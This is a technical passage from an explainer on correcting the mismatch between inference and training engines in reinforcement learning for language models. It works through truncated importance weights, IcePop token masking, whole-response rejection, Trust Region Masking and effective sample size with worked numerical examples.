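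If ten tokens in a row had the same mismatch as the two-token example, the variance would be about 394. Mismatches are usually far smaller than that, but most responses are also much longer than ten tokens. Suppose $\chi^2$ is 0.0004 at every position, roughly the value produced by log-probability gaps of 0.02. The average squared weight is then about 1.5 for a response of 1,000 tokens, 55 for 10,000 tokens and 3,000 for 20,000.

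Li and Liu consider the token-level bias tolerable when the difference comes only from weight updates, which clipping can limit. They consider it dangerous when the difference comes from the engines or from expert routing, which clipping does not control. Their bound alone cannot show how harmful the bias is in practice, because it describes a worst case that real runs may never approach.

*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows how loose such guarantees are. For rewards between 0 and 1, the classical bound on the error in predicting average reward from token ratios is $T(T-1)\delta$, where $T$ is the number of tokens and $\delta$ is the largest KL divergence at any prefix. With 4,096 tokens and $\delta = 0.0001$, the bound allows an error of 1,677, which is useless for a reward that cannot exceed 1.

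The paper derives tighter bounds. One grows with $T^{3/2}$ and gives 35 for the same numbers. Another grows linearly with $T$ and gives 8.2 if the divergence over the whole response is 0.01. Both are still too large to guarantee anything. The $T^{3/2}$ bound would fall below 1 only if $\delta$ were under about 0.000003. Ma and colleagues measured an average divergence of 0.0015 in a mixture-of-experts model, which is 500 times that, and the maximum must be higher. Experiments therefore have to establish whether token-level weighting works in practice.

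### How heavy the tail is

Exact weights can destabilize training when a ratio is very large, which happens when the sampler picks a token to which it gave a much lower probability than the trainer did. A ratio of 1,000, for example, requires a sampler probability of at most 0.001. Such events are rare, so a team can process many batches before one spoils an update. The tokens that Yao and colleagues describe, with a probability of 1 in vLLM and 0 in FSDP, don't cause this problem because their ratio is 0 and exact weighting removes them.

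Yu and colleagues measured how often they occur. They began by separating the disagreement between the engines from the trainer's confidence in the token. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the displacement $\epsilon$ is the trainer's log-odds for the sampled token minus the sampler's. The mismatch ratio is then exactly

$$k = p + (1-p)\,e^{\epsilon}$$

For the rare token above, $e^\epsilon$ is 11 and the ratio is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 11 = 10$. A ratio can be large only if the weighted displacement, $(1-p)e^{\epsilon}$, is large. When the trainer assigns a token a probability $p$ close to 1, $1-p$ is tiny and even a large displacement barely changes the ratio.

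The researchers took a checkpoint from step 86 of a reinforcement learning run on Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, a small mixture-of-experts model. They loaded it into vLLM and a standard training library, and used each to score the same 510,915 tokens from answers to GSM8K problems. The average weighted displacement was 0.16, but the average of its square was 22.9. Without the factor $1-p$, the two averages were 7.07 and 9.2 million. Tokens with a ratio above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the ratio's variance.

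Yu and colleagues bound the mean squared error of the gradient estimate by a constant times the average squared ratio. With exact weights, this bound is more than twenty times the corresponding figure for the spread of unweighted gradients around their own average. The comparison covers only noise and leaves out the bias of unweighted gradients.

The exact figures deserve some caution. In half a million tokens, a single one with a weighted displacement of about 3,400 would be enough to produce an average square of 22.9, so another sample could give a very different number. The answers also came from an earlier checkpoint, from step 57, so they may contain tokens that the step-86 sampler would almost never choose, and such tokens can have unusually large ratios. The imbalance between ratios above and below 1 is more reliable, because a ratio below 1 can never be further than 1 from the average,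 while a ratio above 1 has no such limit.

The size of the displacements also depends on the model's architecture. Yu and colleagues compared about 12 million tokens from the same mixture-of-experts model with as many from a dense model, Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, before any further training of either. Displacements larger than 1 in either direction made up 1.13% of the mixture-of-experts tokens and 0.028% of the dense ones. The largest displacement was 19.38 in the mixture-of-experts model and 2.13 in the dense model. A displacement of 2.13 cannot raise a ratio above 8.4, so exact weights are a much smaller risk in a dense model like this one.

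### Capping the ratio

Since the variance comes almost entirely from large ratios, the usual remedy is to limit them. The statistician Edward Ionides set out the idea in *Truncated Importance Sampling* in 2008, and Espeholt and colleagues applied truncated weights to distributed reinforcement learning ten years later. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the trade as a small bias in return for bounded variance. In August 2025, Yao and colleagues proposed it for the training-inference mismatch. Their rule replaces each token's ratio with

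$$\min(k_t,\, C)$$

for a fixed cap $C$. Ratios below the cap stay as they are, including those near zero.

In the two-token example, the cap affects only the rare token:

| Weights | Average weight | Variance | Rare token's expected weight | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Cap of 2 | 0.92 | 0.012 | 0.02 | 0.072 |
| Cap of 5 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Exact | 1 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0 |

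A token's expected weight is its ratio, after any cap, times the sampler's probability of choosing it. A cap of 2 removes almost all the variance but leaves four fifths of the drift. Some systems then divide all weights by their batch average, which Li describes as a way to reduce random changes in the size of the update. This would bring the average weight from 0.92 back to 1, but it would also raise the drift slightly, to 0.078, because it does not change the balance between the two tokens.

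Most tokens are nothing like this one. For a constant reward of 1, the drift under any cap of at least 1 is

$$\sum_v q_v \min(k_v, C)\, s_v = -\sum_v \max(p_v - C q_v,\, 0)\, s_v$$

because the weighted probability $\min(p_v, Cq_v)$ equals $p_v$ minus the part that the cap cuts off, and $\sum_v p_v s_v$ is zero. A cap of 2 therefore removes all the drift at any prefix where the trainer gives no token more than twice the sampler's probability. Where it gives some tokens more than that, the remaining drift lowers their probability when the reward is positive. Truncation works best when the mismatch consists of many small differences, and worst when a few tokens cause most of it.

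Li lists typical token-level caps of 1.5 to 5. A cap very close to 1 can be worse than no cap. When Yu and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B on GSM8K with a cap of 1.13, its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 28.9% before training to 8.9%. With a cap of 2, accuracy rose to 31.4%. The tighter cap affected only about 4% of tokens, but these were mostly tokens for which the trainer's predictions were uncertain.

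### Yao and colleagues' experiments

Yao and colleagues turned to truncation after trying to fix the inference engine. They made vLLM report the probabilities it had actually used and ran its final layer in 32-bit precision. Both changes helped, but a gap remained. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B, a dense model, with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on 32 H100 processors. The run performed better with truncated weights than without them. By August 22, less than three weeks after the first version of their post, several open-source training libraries had adopted the method, including verl, slime, SkyRL and OpenRLHF.

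The benefit of reweighting depends on the setting. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, a later lecture by Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), compares several. In the 32B DAPO run, the largest difference between the two engines' probabilities for a token was 1.0, the maximum possible. In a DAPO run with a 1.5B model, the differences were smaller, and truncation did not always help, though it did no harm. Model size was not decisive, since the lecture describes the mismatch as possibly negligible for Qwen2.5-32B on the easier GSM8K problems.

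The same lecture tests alternatives to truncation by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with PPO. Only truncation worked consistently. Exact token weights failed, which the researchers attribute to large ratios that amplified the noise in the gradient. Recomputing the old probabilities in the trainer without any correction caused entropy to collapse, meaning the model's choices became too predictable.

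They also tried clipping $p_\theta/q$ in the usual PPO way. PPO's clip removes a token's gradient, whereas truncation only limits the token's weight. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage and a mismatch ratio of 1.3 drops out of the first update, before the trainer's weights have changed. Li and colleagues point out in their paper on trust regions that the clip fails in the opposite way for tokens with negative advantages. The minimum in PPO's objective then selects the unclipped term, so large ratios are not limited. If the sampler gives such a token a probability of 0.001 and the trainer gives it 0.9, the token enters the update with a weight of 900.

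The most demanding tests use quantized samplers, which generate responses faster but increase the mismatch. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025) report that generating responses took about 70% of the training time in the 32B DAPO setting. Their FlashRL package runs the sampler in 8 bits while the trainer stays in BF16. Without truncation, the 8-bit run's accuracy on AIME problems fell well below that of a run with a BF16 sampler. With truncation, it matched a BF16 run that also used truncation and did better than a BF16 run without it. The last result suggests that the correction matters more than the sampler's precision, at least for this model.

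On GSM8K with the 0.5B model, truncation worked with both 8-bit formats the team tried, INT8 (integer) and FP8 (floating-point). INT8 was the harder case because it produced the larger KL divergence between the engines. It raised the largest difference in a token's probability from about 0.4 to about 1.0.

verl's documentation reports similar results for Qwen3-8B-Base. With a cap of 2, training with an FP8 sampler closely followed training with a BF16 one, but without the cap, accuracy dropped clearly. Generation became 12% to 18% faster, depending on the software version. If generation also took 70% of the time in these runs, the whole run would be about 8% to 11% shorter.

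These comparisons change the correction and keep the engines the same, so they are good evidence that truncated weights improve training in the cases the teams tried. A fixed cap may still stop working as training continues. *AIS* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) finds that the mismatch from a quantized sampler changes during training, and adjusts the strength of the correction accordingly. *Beyond Precision* treats caps and masks as heuristics that can themselves cause training to collapse in long runs.

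### Capping the weight of a whole response

Li and Liu recommend truncating the whole-response product when the mismatch is large:

$$w_{\text{seq}} = \min\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T} k_t,\; C\Big)$$

Every token in the response receives this weight. Li gives typical caps of 2 to 10, higher than for single tokens because the product varies more. The cap prevents exponential variance, since no squared weight can exceed $C^2$, but it also brings back some bias. In the summary, Li calls the truncated estimator unbiased, which is true only of the uncapped product.

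How much of the correction remains after capping depends heavily on response length. If every token's ratio were 1.1, the product over ten tokens would be about 2.6, and a cap of 5 would not change it. Over a hundred tokens, the product would be about 13,780, and the cap would reduce it by a factor of more than 2,700. If every ratio were 0.9, the product over a hundred tokens would be about 0.00003. The cap doesn't raise small products, so such a response would contribute almost nothing to the update.

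Small products are more common than large ones. When the sampler generates the tokens, the average of $\log k_t$ is minus the KL divergence from sampler to trainer, so it is negative whenever their probabilities differ. With Ma and colleagues' figure of 0.0015 per token, the logarithms in a 4,096-token response would sum to about −6.1 on average, which corresponds to a weight of 0.002. For the weights to average 1, a few responses must have very large products, which the cap cuts. Token-level truncation avoids this compounding because a token's weight does not depend on the length of its response, but it does not correct the distribution of prefixes, which still comes from the sampler.

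## What changes when tokens or whole responses are dropped?

Truncation keeps every token in the update, including those whose ratios may be too extreme to trust. Masking drops such tokens one at a time, and response rejection drops whole responses. Both methods make the updates less noisy, but they also change what the model learns, because the dropped tokens are not a random sample.

### How IcePop masks tokens

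Zhao and colleagues introduced a token mask called IcePop in September 2025, a month after Yao and colleagues proposed truncation for the same problem. *Every Step Evolves* describes the version that trained Ring-1T. It multiplies GRPO's clipped objective by a function $\mathcal{M}$ of the mismatch ratio:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \mathcal{M}(k_{i,t})\,\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\right]$$

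$$\mathcal{M}(k) = \begin{cases} k & \text{if } \alpha \le k \le \beta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$G$ is the number of responses to a prompt, and $T_i$ is the number of tokens in response $i$. For Ring-1T's training on reasoning problems, the Ling Team set $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 5$. A token with a ratio between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ is weighted by that ratio, as in ordinary importance sampling, and a token outside this range contributes nothing. IcePop therefore corrects some tokens and discards others, which is known as masked importance sampling. Zhao and colleagues list GLM-5 and ERNIE-4.5-VL among the models whose developers have since used it.

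The ratio $k$ compares the two engines at the weights that generated the response, so later updates do not change the mask, and PPO's clip on $\rho$ still has to limit them. The formula divides by the full length $T_i$, so dropping some tokens does not increase the weight of the rest.

IcePop and truncation treat the same ratios differently:

| Mismatch ratio | Weight with a cap of 2 | Weight under IcePop |
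|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 2 | 0 |

Truncation and IcePop give nearly the same result for very small ratios, because a weight of 0.1 is already close to zero. For ratios between 2 and 5, IcePop applies the full correction and truncation applies only part of it. Above 5, truncation gives a token its largest possible weight, while IcePop gives it zero. At IcePop's limit, a ratio of 4.99 produces a weight of 4.99 but 5.01 produces zero, so a small rounding error can determine whether a token has a large effect or none.

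The Ling Team argues for discarding tokens with extreme ratios because such ratios are a sign of noise. On this view, a ratio of 10 is evidence that the calculation has gone wrong for that token, so it should not determine the token's weight. Truncation would reduce the weight but still train on the token. The team found that such small disturbances can grow during training until benchmark scores stop improving.

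The blog post *a geometric view of off-policy sequence masking* (2026) adds a numerical reason for dropping samples instead of capping their ratios. Extreme ratios typically arise when the sampler's probability is near the limit of its numerical precision, where importance sampling breaks down. Capping the ratio limits the damage from each such token, but the token still enters the update and can cause persistent bias as well as noise.

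This argument is strongest when the disagreement would not recur. Ma and colleagues found that a mixture-of-experts model can give different probabilities when the same training engine processes the same text twice. If a token's ratio is 10 only because the router picked a different expert, a second pass might give a ratio near 1. With a quantized sampler, however, much of the error comes from rounding the same weights the same way every time. Its ratios then reflect a stable difference between two distributions, which is what importance sampling is meant to correct.

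### What a token mask leaves uncorrected

The earlier two-token example shows the harm of masking when a large ratio is real. The sampler gives a common token a probability of 0.99 and a rare one 0.01, while the trainer gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Every response earns a reward of 1, so the correct average update is zero.

The rare token's ratio is 10, so IcePop drops it. The common token keeps its weight of about 0.909, and its score is 0.1. The average update is then

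$$0.99 \times 0.909 \times 0.1 = 0.09$$

This is exactly the drift without any correction, because the mask removes the rare token's contribution of −0.09, which would have canceled it.

Masking causes much less drift if the two distributions are swapped. The sampler then gives the rare token a probability of 0.1 and the trainer gives it 0.01, so its ratio is 0.1. IcePop still drops the rare token, but the common token's score is now 0.01 and its ratio is 1.1, so the drift is $0.9 \times 1.1 \times 0.01$, or about 0.01. Truncation at 2 leaves no drift, because both ratios are below the cap and stay unchanged.

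| Weights | Drift when the rare token's ratio is 10 | Drift when it is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| Cap of 2 | 0.072 | 0 |
| IcePop, 0.5 to 5 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Exact | 0 | 0 |

A positive value makes the common token more probable. The variance of the weights also depends on the direction of the mismatch. When the ratio is 10, masking cuts the variance from 0.82 to 0.008. When the ratio is 0.1, masking slightly raises the variance, from 0.09 to 0.11, because a weight of zero is further from the average than a weight of 0.1. In this example, nearly all the benefit of a two-sided mask comes from its upper limit.

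For a vocabulary of any size and a constant reward of 1, the drift that remains after IcePop's mask is

$$\sum_{v\ \text{kept}} q_v k_v s_v = \sum_{v\ \text{kept}} p_v s_v = -\sum_{v\ \text{masked}} p_v s_v$$

The last step holds because the trainer's scores average to zero over the vocabulary. Masking a token therefore leaves an error proportional to its probability under the trainer, $p_v$. Truncating at a cap $C$ leaves an error proportional to only the part above the cap, $p_v - Cq_v$. With a cap of 2, that part is 80% of $p_v$ when the ratio $p_v/q_v$ is 10 and 99.8% when it is 1,000, so masking and truncation leave almost the same error for the most extreme tokens.

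Masking can increase drift compared with no correction. In the two-token case, let $p$ and $q$ be the rare token's probabilities under the trainer and sampler. The drift is $p - q$ without correction and $p - p^2$ if the mask drops the rare token, so masking is worse whenever $q$ is larger than $p^2$. With $p = 0.1$, masking is worse for every masked ratio $p/q$ between 5 and 10. The two drifts in the table are equal because the ratio there is exactly 10.

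Some masks omit the weights. For example, verl can keep every token inside the accepted range at full weight and drop the rest. In the example with the ratio of 10, this raises the drift to $0.99 \times 0.1 = 0.099$, because it also removes the common token's small downward correction.

A mask affects the learning signal as well as the drift. Suppose, in the same example, that the rare token opens the only method that solves the problem, so responses that use it earn 1 and all others earn 0. The exact update toward the rare token is 0.09. Truncation at 2 reduces it to 0.018, and using no correction reduces it to 0.009. Both updates are too small but in the right direction. IcePop reduces the update to zero because every rewarded response contains the rare token, and the mask removes that token's score. Later tokens in those responses still enter the update, but training on them cannot teach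 the model to choose the method.

How much dropping tokens matters depends on which ones the mask drops. In the Ling Team's experiments on Ring-mini-2.0, a 16.8-billion-parameter model, the mask dropped only one or two tokens in a thousand, but these had higher entropy than average, meaning the model was less certain what to write next. The team takes this as a sign that the masked tokens are important in training. Such uncertainty would be useful, for example, when the model is choosing between two ways to solve a problem.

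When the team widened the range to 0.4–5, training stayed stable, but narrowing it to 0.5–2 immediately destabilized training, making gradients erratic and sharply increasing the gap between the engines. This suggests that high-ratio tokens are not only noise, because dropping more noise should have been harmless. The drift formula may explain the result, since a ratio between 2 and 5 is often a real difference, and dropping the token leaves its whole probability uncorrected.

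### Why a single bad token might spoil a response

Suppose the sampler generates a token at position 50 to which the trainer assigns a very low probability. A token mask drops that token, but training still uses the thousands of tokens after it, which all follow a prefix that the trainer would almost never generate. As with truncated token weights, the prefixes still come from the sampler.

In the paper on Trust Region Masking, Li and colleagues argue for rejecting whole responses mainly because masking individual tokens does not restore the theoretical guarantees for policy-gradient updates. Those guarantees require the trainer and sampler to be close at every prefix. Masking a token removes its term from the gradient but does not bring the two models any closer. Li and colleagues conclude that one bad token makes the entire response unreliable evidence about the trainer's average reward.

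There is a middle course between judging each token alone and rejecting everything. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a token mask, part of a method called CPPO, that becomes stricter when the preceding text has already diverged. Let $D_t$ be the divergence at token $t$, and let $w_t$ be a weight that falls steadily from 1 at the first token to a chosen minimum at the last. The threshold for token $t$ is

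$$c_t = \min\Big\{\delta,\ \ \delta + \delta_b \sum_{s<t} w_s - \sum_{s<t} w_s D_s\Big\}$$

The mask drops a token if $w_t D_t$ exceeds $c_t$, unless the update would move the token's probability ratio back toward 1.

The constant $\delta_b$ is the divergence allowed per token. If $\delta = 0.05$, $\delta_b = 0.01$ and we ignore the position weights, ten tokens have a total allowance of 0.10. If their divergences sum to 0.13, the threshold for the next token falls to $0.05 + 0.10 - 0.13 = 0.02$. A divergence of 0.03 would pass after a prefix with little or no divergence, but it fails here. The running total includes tokens that the mask has dropped, because later tokens still follow from them. If the total instead reaches 0.15, the threshold is zero, and the mask drops every token whose update would widen the gap until the allowance grows enough to raise the threshold above zero.

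### How to score a whole response

A team that rejects whole responses has to reduce thousands of token ratios to one number. Many of the available scores build on three estimates of the KL divergence, K1, K2 and K3:

$$K1_t = -\log k_t, \qquad K2_t = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log k_t)^2, \qquad K3_t = k_t - 1 - \log k_t$$

K1 and K3 both average to the KL divergence from sampler to trainer when the sampler generates the tokens. K1 does so by definition. K3 adds $k_t - 1$ to K1, and this term averages to zero because exact ratios average to 1. K2's average only approximates the divergence, but K2 gives a ratio and its inverse the same value.

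| Rule | Score for the response | Example of an accepted range |
|---|---|---|
| Product | $\prod_t k_t$ | 0.5 to 2 |
| Geometric mean | $\big(\prod_t k_t\big)^{1/T}$ | 0.999 to 1.001 |
| Mean K3 | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (k_t - 1 - \log k_t)$ | up to 0.001–0.01 |
| Mean absolute deviation | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \lvert k_t - 1\rvert$ | up to 0.03–0.10 |
| Mean absolute log-ratio | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \lvert\log k_t\rvert$ | – |
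| Trust Region Masking | $\max_t$ of the exact KL divergence | up to 0.05 |

The ranges for the first three rules come from Li's documentation for verl, and the others from the paper on Trust Region Masking. Summed K1 is minus the logarithm of the product, and average K1 is minus the logarithm of the geometric mean, so limiting either is equivalent to limiting the corresponding product or mean. Summing K3 instead of averaging it multiplies the score by the length of the response, so a fixed limit becomes stricter for longer responses.

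The product is the ratio that exact importance sampling requires. Liu and colleagues use it for masked importance sampling of whole responses, weighting each response by its product if the product is below a limit and by zero otherwise. Li recommends this masking over truncation when the mismatch is severe and the responses with extreme weights are probably garbage. Liu and colleagues note that the software company Cognition used the same kind of masking to train its code-search model SWE-grep.

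The product of the token ratios compounds with length. If every token has a ratio of 1.001, a limit of 2 on the product accepts a response of 100 tokens but rejects one of 2,000, even though the tokens in both are equally well matched. Li calls this the length trap because a model trained under such a rule learns mostly from short responses.

A lower limit has the same effect. With Ma and colleagues' estimate of 0.0015 per token, the product for an average response falls to 0.5 after about 460 tokens.

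The geometric mean averages the log-ratios instead of adding them, so a response of 100 tokens and one of 2,000 get the same score if their average log-ratios are equal. The limits have to be very tight, because an average over thousands of tokens varies little. Ma and colleagues' estimate corresponds to a geometric mean of about 0.9985, which is just outside the example range. A team should therefore measure the typical value for its own model before it sets a limit around 1.

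Averaging also lets errors in opposite directions cancel. If one token has a ratio of 10 and another has a ratio of 0.1, their product and geometric mean are both 1, so both rules treat the two tokens as a perfect match. Averaging absolute log-ratios measures the size of the errors and ignores their direction. The two tokens have log-ratios of +2.3 and −2.3, which average to zero, but their absolute values average to 2.3. In *MusaCoder*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) designed a response mask called MirrorPop to estimate the size of the drift between sampler and trainer more accurately. They used it to train models that write programs for graphics processors, where long exchanges with a compiler make badly mismatched responses more common.

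K3 is never negative, so its terms do not cancel either. However, it is asymmetric, since a ratio of 10 adds 6.7 to the sum and a ratio of 0.1 adds only 1.4. K2 adds 2.65 for either ratio.

Three hypothetical responses, each 2,000 tokens long, show how much the choice of score matters. In response A, every token has a ratio of 1.0005. In B, one token has a ratio of 10, another has a ratio of 0.1, and the rest have a ratio of 1. In C, one token has a ratio of 0.001 and the rest have a ratio of 1.

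| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 2.72 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Geometric mean | 1.0005 | 1 | 0.9966 |
| Mean K3 | 0.0000001 | 0.0041 | 0.0030 |
| Mean absolute log-ratio | 0.0005 | 0.0023 | 0.0035 |
| Largest K2 | 0.0000001 | 2.65 | 23.9 |

Limiting the product to between 0.5 and 2 rejects A, the most harmless of the three, and accepts B. A limit on the geometric mean accepts A and B and rejects C. A K3 limit of 0.001 rejects B and C, but a limit of 0.01 accepts all three.

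Every average also makes isolated errors harder to detect in long responses. If B had 20,000 tokens and the same two outliers, its mean K3 would be 0.0004 and it would pass even the stricter limit. Only the largest single-token score stays the same at any length, so a team worried about isolated outliers needs either a limit on that score or a separate token mask. Li recommends filtering whole responses with a geometric or K3 filter, then applying truncated token weights to those that pass.

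### Trust Region Masking

Trust Region Masking uses such a maximum, but it does not rely on the ratio of the token that the sampler happened to choose. At every position it computes the exact KL divergence over the whole vocabulary:

$$D_t = \sum_v q_v \log\frac{q_v}{p_v}$$

Here $p_v$ is the trainer's probability under its current weights, so the score includes staleness as well as mismatch. The method accepts a response only if $\max_t D_t \le \delta$. The update applies importance weights to the tokens of accepted responses and divides the sum by the original batch size, so rejecting some responses does not give the others more weight.

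The exact divergence depends on the prefix, not on the next token. In the two-token example, $D_t$ is 0.071, so with a limit of 0.05, Trust Region Masking rejects every response that reaches this prefix. IcePop would drop only the rare token, which would make the policy drift toward the common one. Trust Region Masking avoids that imbalance at this prefix but creates another one earlier, because it discards many of the responses containing choices that tend to lead to such prefixes, whether their rewards are high or low.

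The exact calculation requires the sampler's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. For a response of 4,096 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, storing these probabilities at 2 bytes each would take about 1.2 gigabytes. Where this is impractical, Li and colleagues suggest K2 for the maximum and K3 for averages, but their guarantee then no longer strictly applies.

The guarantee concerns the difference in average reward between the trainer, $J(p_\theta)$, and the sampler, $J(q)$. Let $u_t = p_\theta/q$ be the total ratio for token $t$. From the sampler's responses, a team can estimate the difference as

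$$L = \mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[R \sum_{t=1}^{T} (u_t - 1)\Big]$$

Li and colleagues prove that if the divergence is at most $\delta$ at every prefix that can occur, then

$$\big|\,J(p_\theta) - J(q) - L\,\big| \le B^*$$

where $B^*$ is the smallest of several bounds that depend on $\delta$ and the response length. Whenever $L$ is larger than $B^*$, the trainer's average reward is certain to be higher than the sampler's.

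This guarantee applies only if the divergence is small at every possible prefix, in which case every response passes and the mask removes nothing. If the mask rejects even one response, that response contains a prefix where the divergence is too large, so the guarantee does not apply. Li and colleagues acknowledge this. They describe the mask as a test of the condition and as protection against destructive updates, and they do not claim that it makes the guarantee true. Their objection to token masks, that dropping gradient terms leaves the two models unchanged, therefore also applies to response rejection.

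For the earlier case of 4,096 tokens and $\delta = 0.0001$, even the paper's best bound is 4.1. That is too large to certify a realistic update, although the paper calls its guarantees the first useful ones for long responses. The experiments used a limit of 0.05, which is 500 times looser than the $\delta$ in this example.

A second theorem drops the condition and counts the cost of rejection directly:

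$$J(p_\theta) - J(q) \ge L_{\text{masked}} - B_{\mathcal{A}} - r - D_{\text{TV}}$$

Here $r$ is the share of the sampler's responses that the mask rejects, $D_{\text{TV}}$ is the total variation distance between the two models over whole responses, and $B_{\mathcal{A}}$ bounds the error on accepted responses. The last two terms appear because the mask provides no information about rewards on rejected responses. In the worst case, the trainer loses all the reward that the sampler received on those responses.

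If the mask rejects 5% of responses, the estimated improvement has to exceed 0.05 even if the other terms are zero. $B_{\mathcal{A}}$ is a bigger problem, because if accepted responses may contain log-ratios of up to 0.01 per token, the error factor for a token followed by 1,000 others is $e^{10} - 1$, or about 22,000.

A low rejection rate does not ensure a small bias, either. Li and colleagues point out that rejected responses tend to have large importance weights. Likewise, the rare token in the two-token example makes up 1% of what the sampler writes but 10% of what the trainer would write.

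The practical evidence is more encouraging. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems, with vLLM as the inference engine and FSDP as the training engine. Training was stable when they limited either the maximum divergence to 0.05 or the average divergence to 0.001. Doubling either limit on its own made training fail, but using both doubled limits together worked, presumably because the limit on the maximum caught isolated errors and the limit on the average caught many small ones. The comparison run used PPO's clip, so the experiment supports response rejection over clipping but does not show whether a token mask would have been enough.

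A maximum has its own length bias. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the limit, a response of 1,000 tokens passes 90% of the time and one of 10,000 tokens only 37%. Li and colleagues therefore also propose scores that average over the response. The simplest is the mean absolute deviation in the table above. Another gives early tokens more weight, since an error near the start affects more of the text. Averages can slightly favor long responses, because their scores vary less around the typical value and so rarely exceed a loose limit by chance.

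### Why DeepSeek drops only wrong answers

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a large open-weight model, describes a rule that also depends on the advantage. It gives every token in a response a weight of zero if

$$A < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\frac{q(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})} > \delta$$

The average on the left is K1, computed with the trainer's current weights and the probabilities that the inference engine recorded. *A geometric view of off-policy sequence masking* shows that the test is equivalent to requiring that the geometric mean of $p_\theta/q$ be below $e^{-\delta}$. Liu and colleagues therefore describe DeepSeek's rule as an adoption of their geometric mask. However, DeepSeek's rule is one-sided, because it drops a response only if the response is less probable under the trainer than under the sampler. It also never drops a response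 with a positive advantage.

The same blog post points out that this average combines a mismatch term, which is fixed once the sampler has written the response, with a staleness term, which changes with every gradient step. A wrong answer can therefore pass the test in the first mini-batch and fail it in a later one. The single limit $\delta$ covers both terms.

DeepSeek explains the asymmetry by saying that a model benefits most from learning from its own mistakes, while wrong answers it would no longer give can mislead or destabilize training. The gradient supports this. When a token with probability $p$ has a negative advantage, the update lowers that token's raw output in proportion to $1 - p$ and raises the outputs of the other tokens in proportion to their probabilities. If $p$ is already 0.001, the downward push is almost at full strength even though the token has little probability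 left to lose, so the update mainly makes the most probable alternatives even more probable.

A positive advantage instead raises the probability of an unlikely token, and the push weakens as $p$ grows. Correct answers to which the trainer assigns low probability are therefore relatively safe to keep, and they may be especially valuable because the model would seldom produce them again. PPO's clip also limits the push on wrong tokens, but it acts on individual tokens and leaves the rest of the response in the update.

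But this selection adds a bias. In the earlier group of eight responses, the two correct ones have advantages of +0.75 and the six wrong ones −0.25. If the mask drops two of the wrong answers, the remaining advantages add up to +0.5 instead of zero. This undoes part of GRPO's centering and lets drift pull the trainer toward the sampler. A rule that ignored the advantage would sometimes drop correct answers too, and the errors would partly cancel. This mask drops only responses with negative advantages, so the dropped answers always end up more probable than after a full update.

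How harmful this is depends on why the response failed the test. If the cause is staleness, the updated model already gives the mistake a lower probability, and the sampler will make it less often once it receives the new weights. If the cause is a mismatch between the engines, synchronizing the weights does not help. The sampler will keep making a mistake that has a low probability under the trainer, and the mask will keep removing the penalty for it. The finished model could then still make the mistake when it is served with a similar inference engine.

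DeepSeek reduces this risk by making the trainer reuse the sampler's expert choices, which leaves less mismatch for the mask to catch. It reports that the mask made some otherwise unstable training runs more stable, but it does not separate the mask's effect on stale responses from its effect on mismatched ones.

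## How much training data does each approach waste?

Training can waste data even when it discards nothing. If one token has a weight of 8 and the rest have a weight of 1, the heavy token dominates the average, and the others do little to reduce the noise. Effective sample size measures this loss. It is the number of equally weighted samples that would give about the same precision as the weighted batch.

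### Effective sample size

Suppose each of $n$ samples provides a value $f_i$, and these values are independent with the same variance $\sigma^2$. Their weighted average then has variance

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{\sum_i w_i^2}{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Weighting the samples changes the variance of their average from $\sigma^2/n$ to $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. The effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ equals $n$ when all weights are the same and falls as they become more unequal.

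Take a batch of ten tokens, eight with a mismatch ratio of 1, one with 0.3 and one with 8:

| Weights | Sum | Sum of squares | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Exact | 16.3 | 72.09 | 3.7 |
| Cap of 2 | 10.3 | 12.09 | 8.8 |
| IcePop, 0.5 to 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Exact weighting keeps all ten tokens, but its effective sample size is less than four because one token supplies 49% of the total weight. IcePop discards two tokens, but its effective sample size is more than twice as large. Truncation does slightly better than IcePop because it keeps some information from both outliers.

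Effective size measures noise but not bias, because its formula contains only the weights. Uncorrected training therefore gets a perfect 10 in the first row, although it leaves all the drift in place. A team that tried to maximize effective size would never correct anything.

The formula also assumes independent samples, but the tokens of one response share an advantage and a context. To account for this correlation, Yu and colleagues replace $n$ with $n/(1+(n-1)\bar\rho)$, where $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between the tokens' gradient contributions. With an average correlation of 0.01, 1,000 tokens are equivalent to about 91 independent ones. A batch can therefore contain much less information than its token count suggests, even when every token has equal weight.

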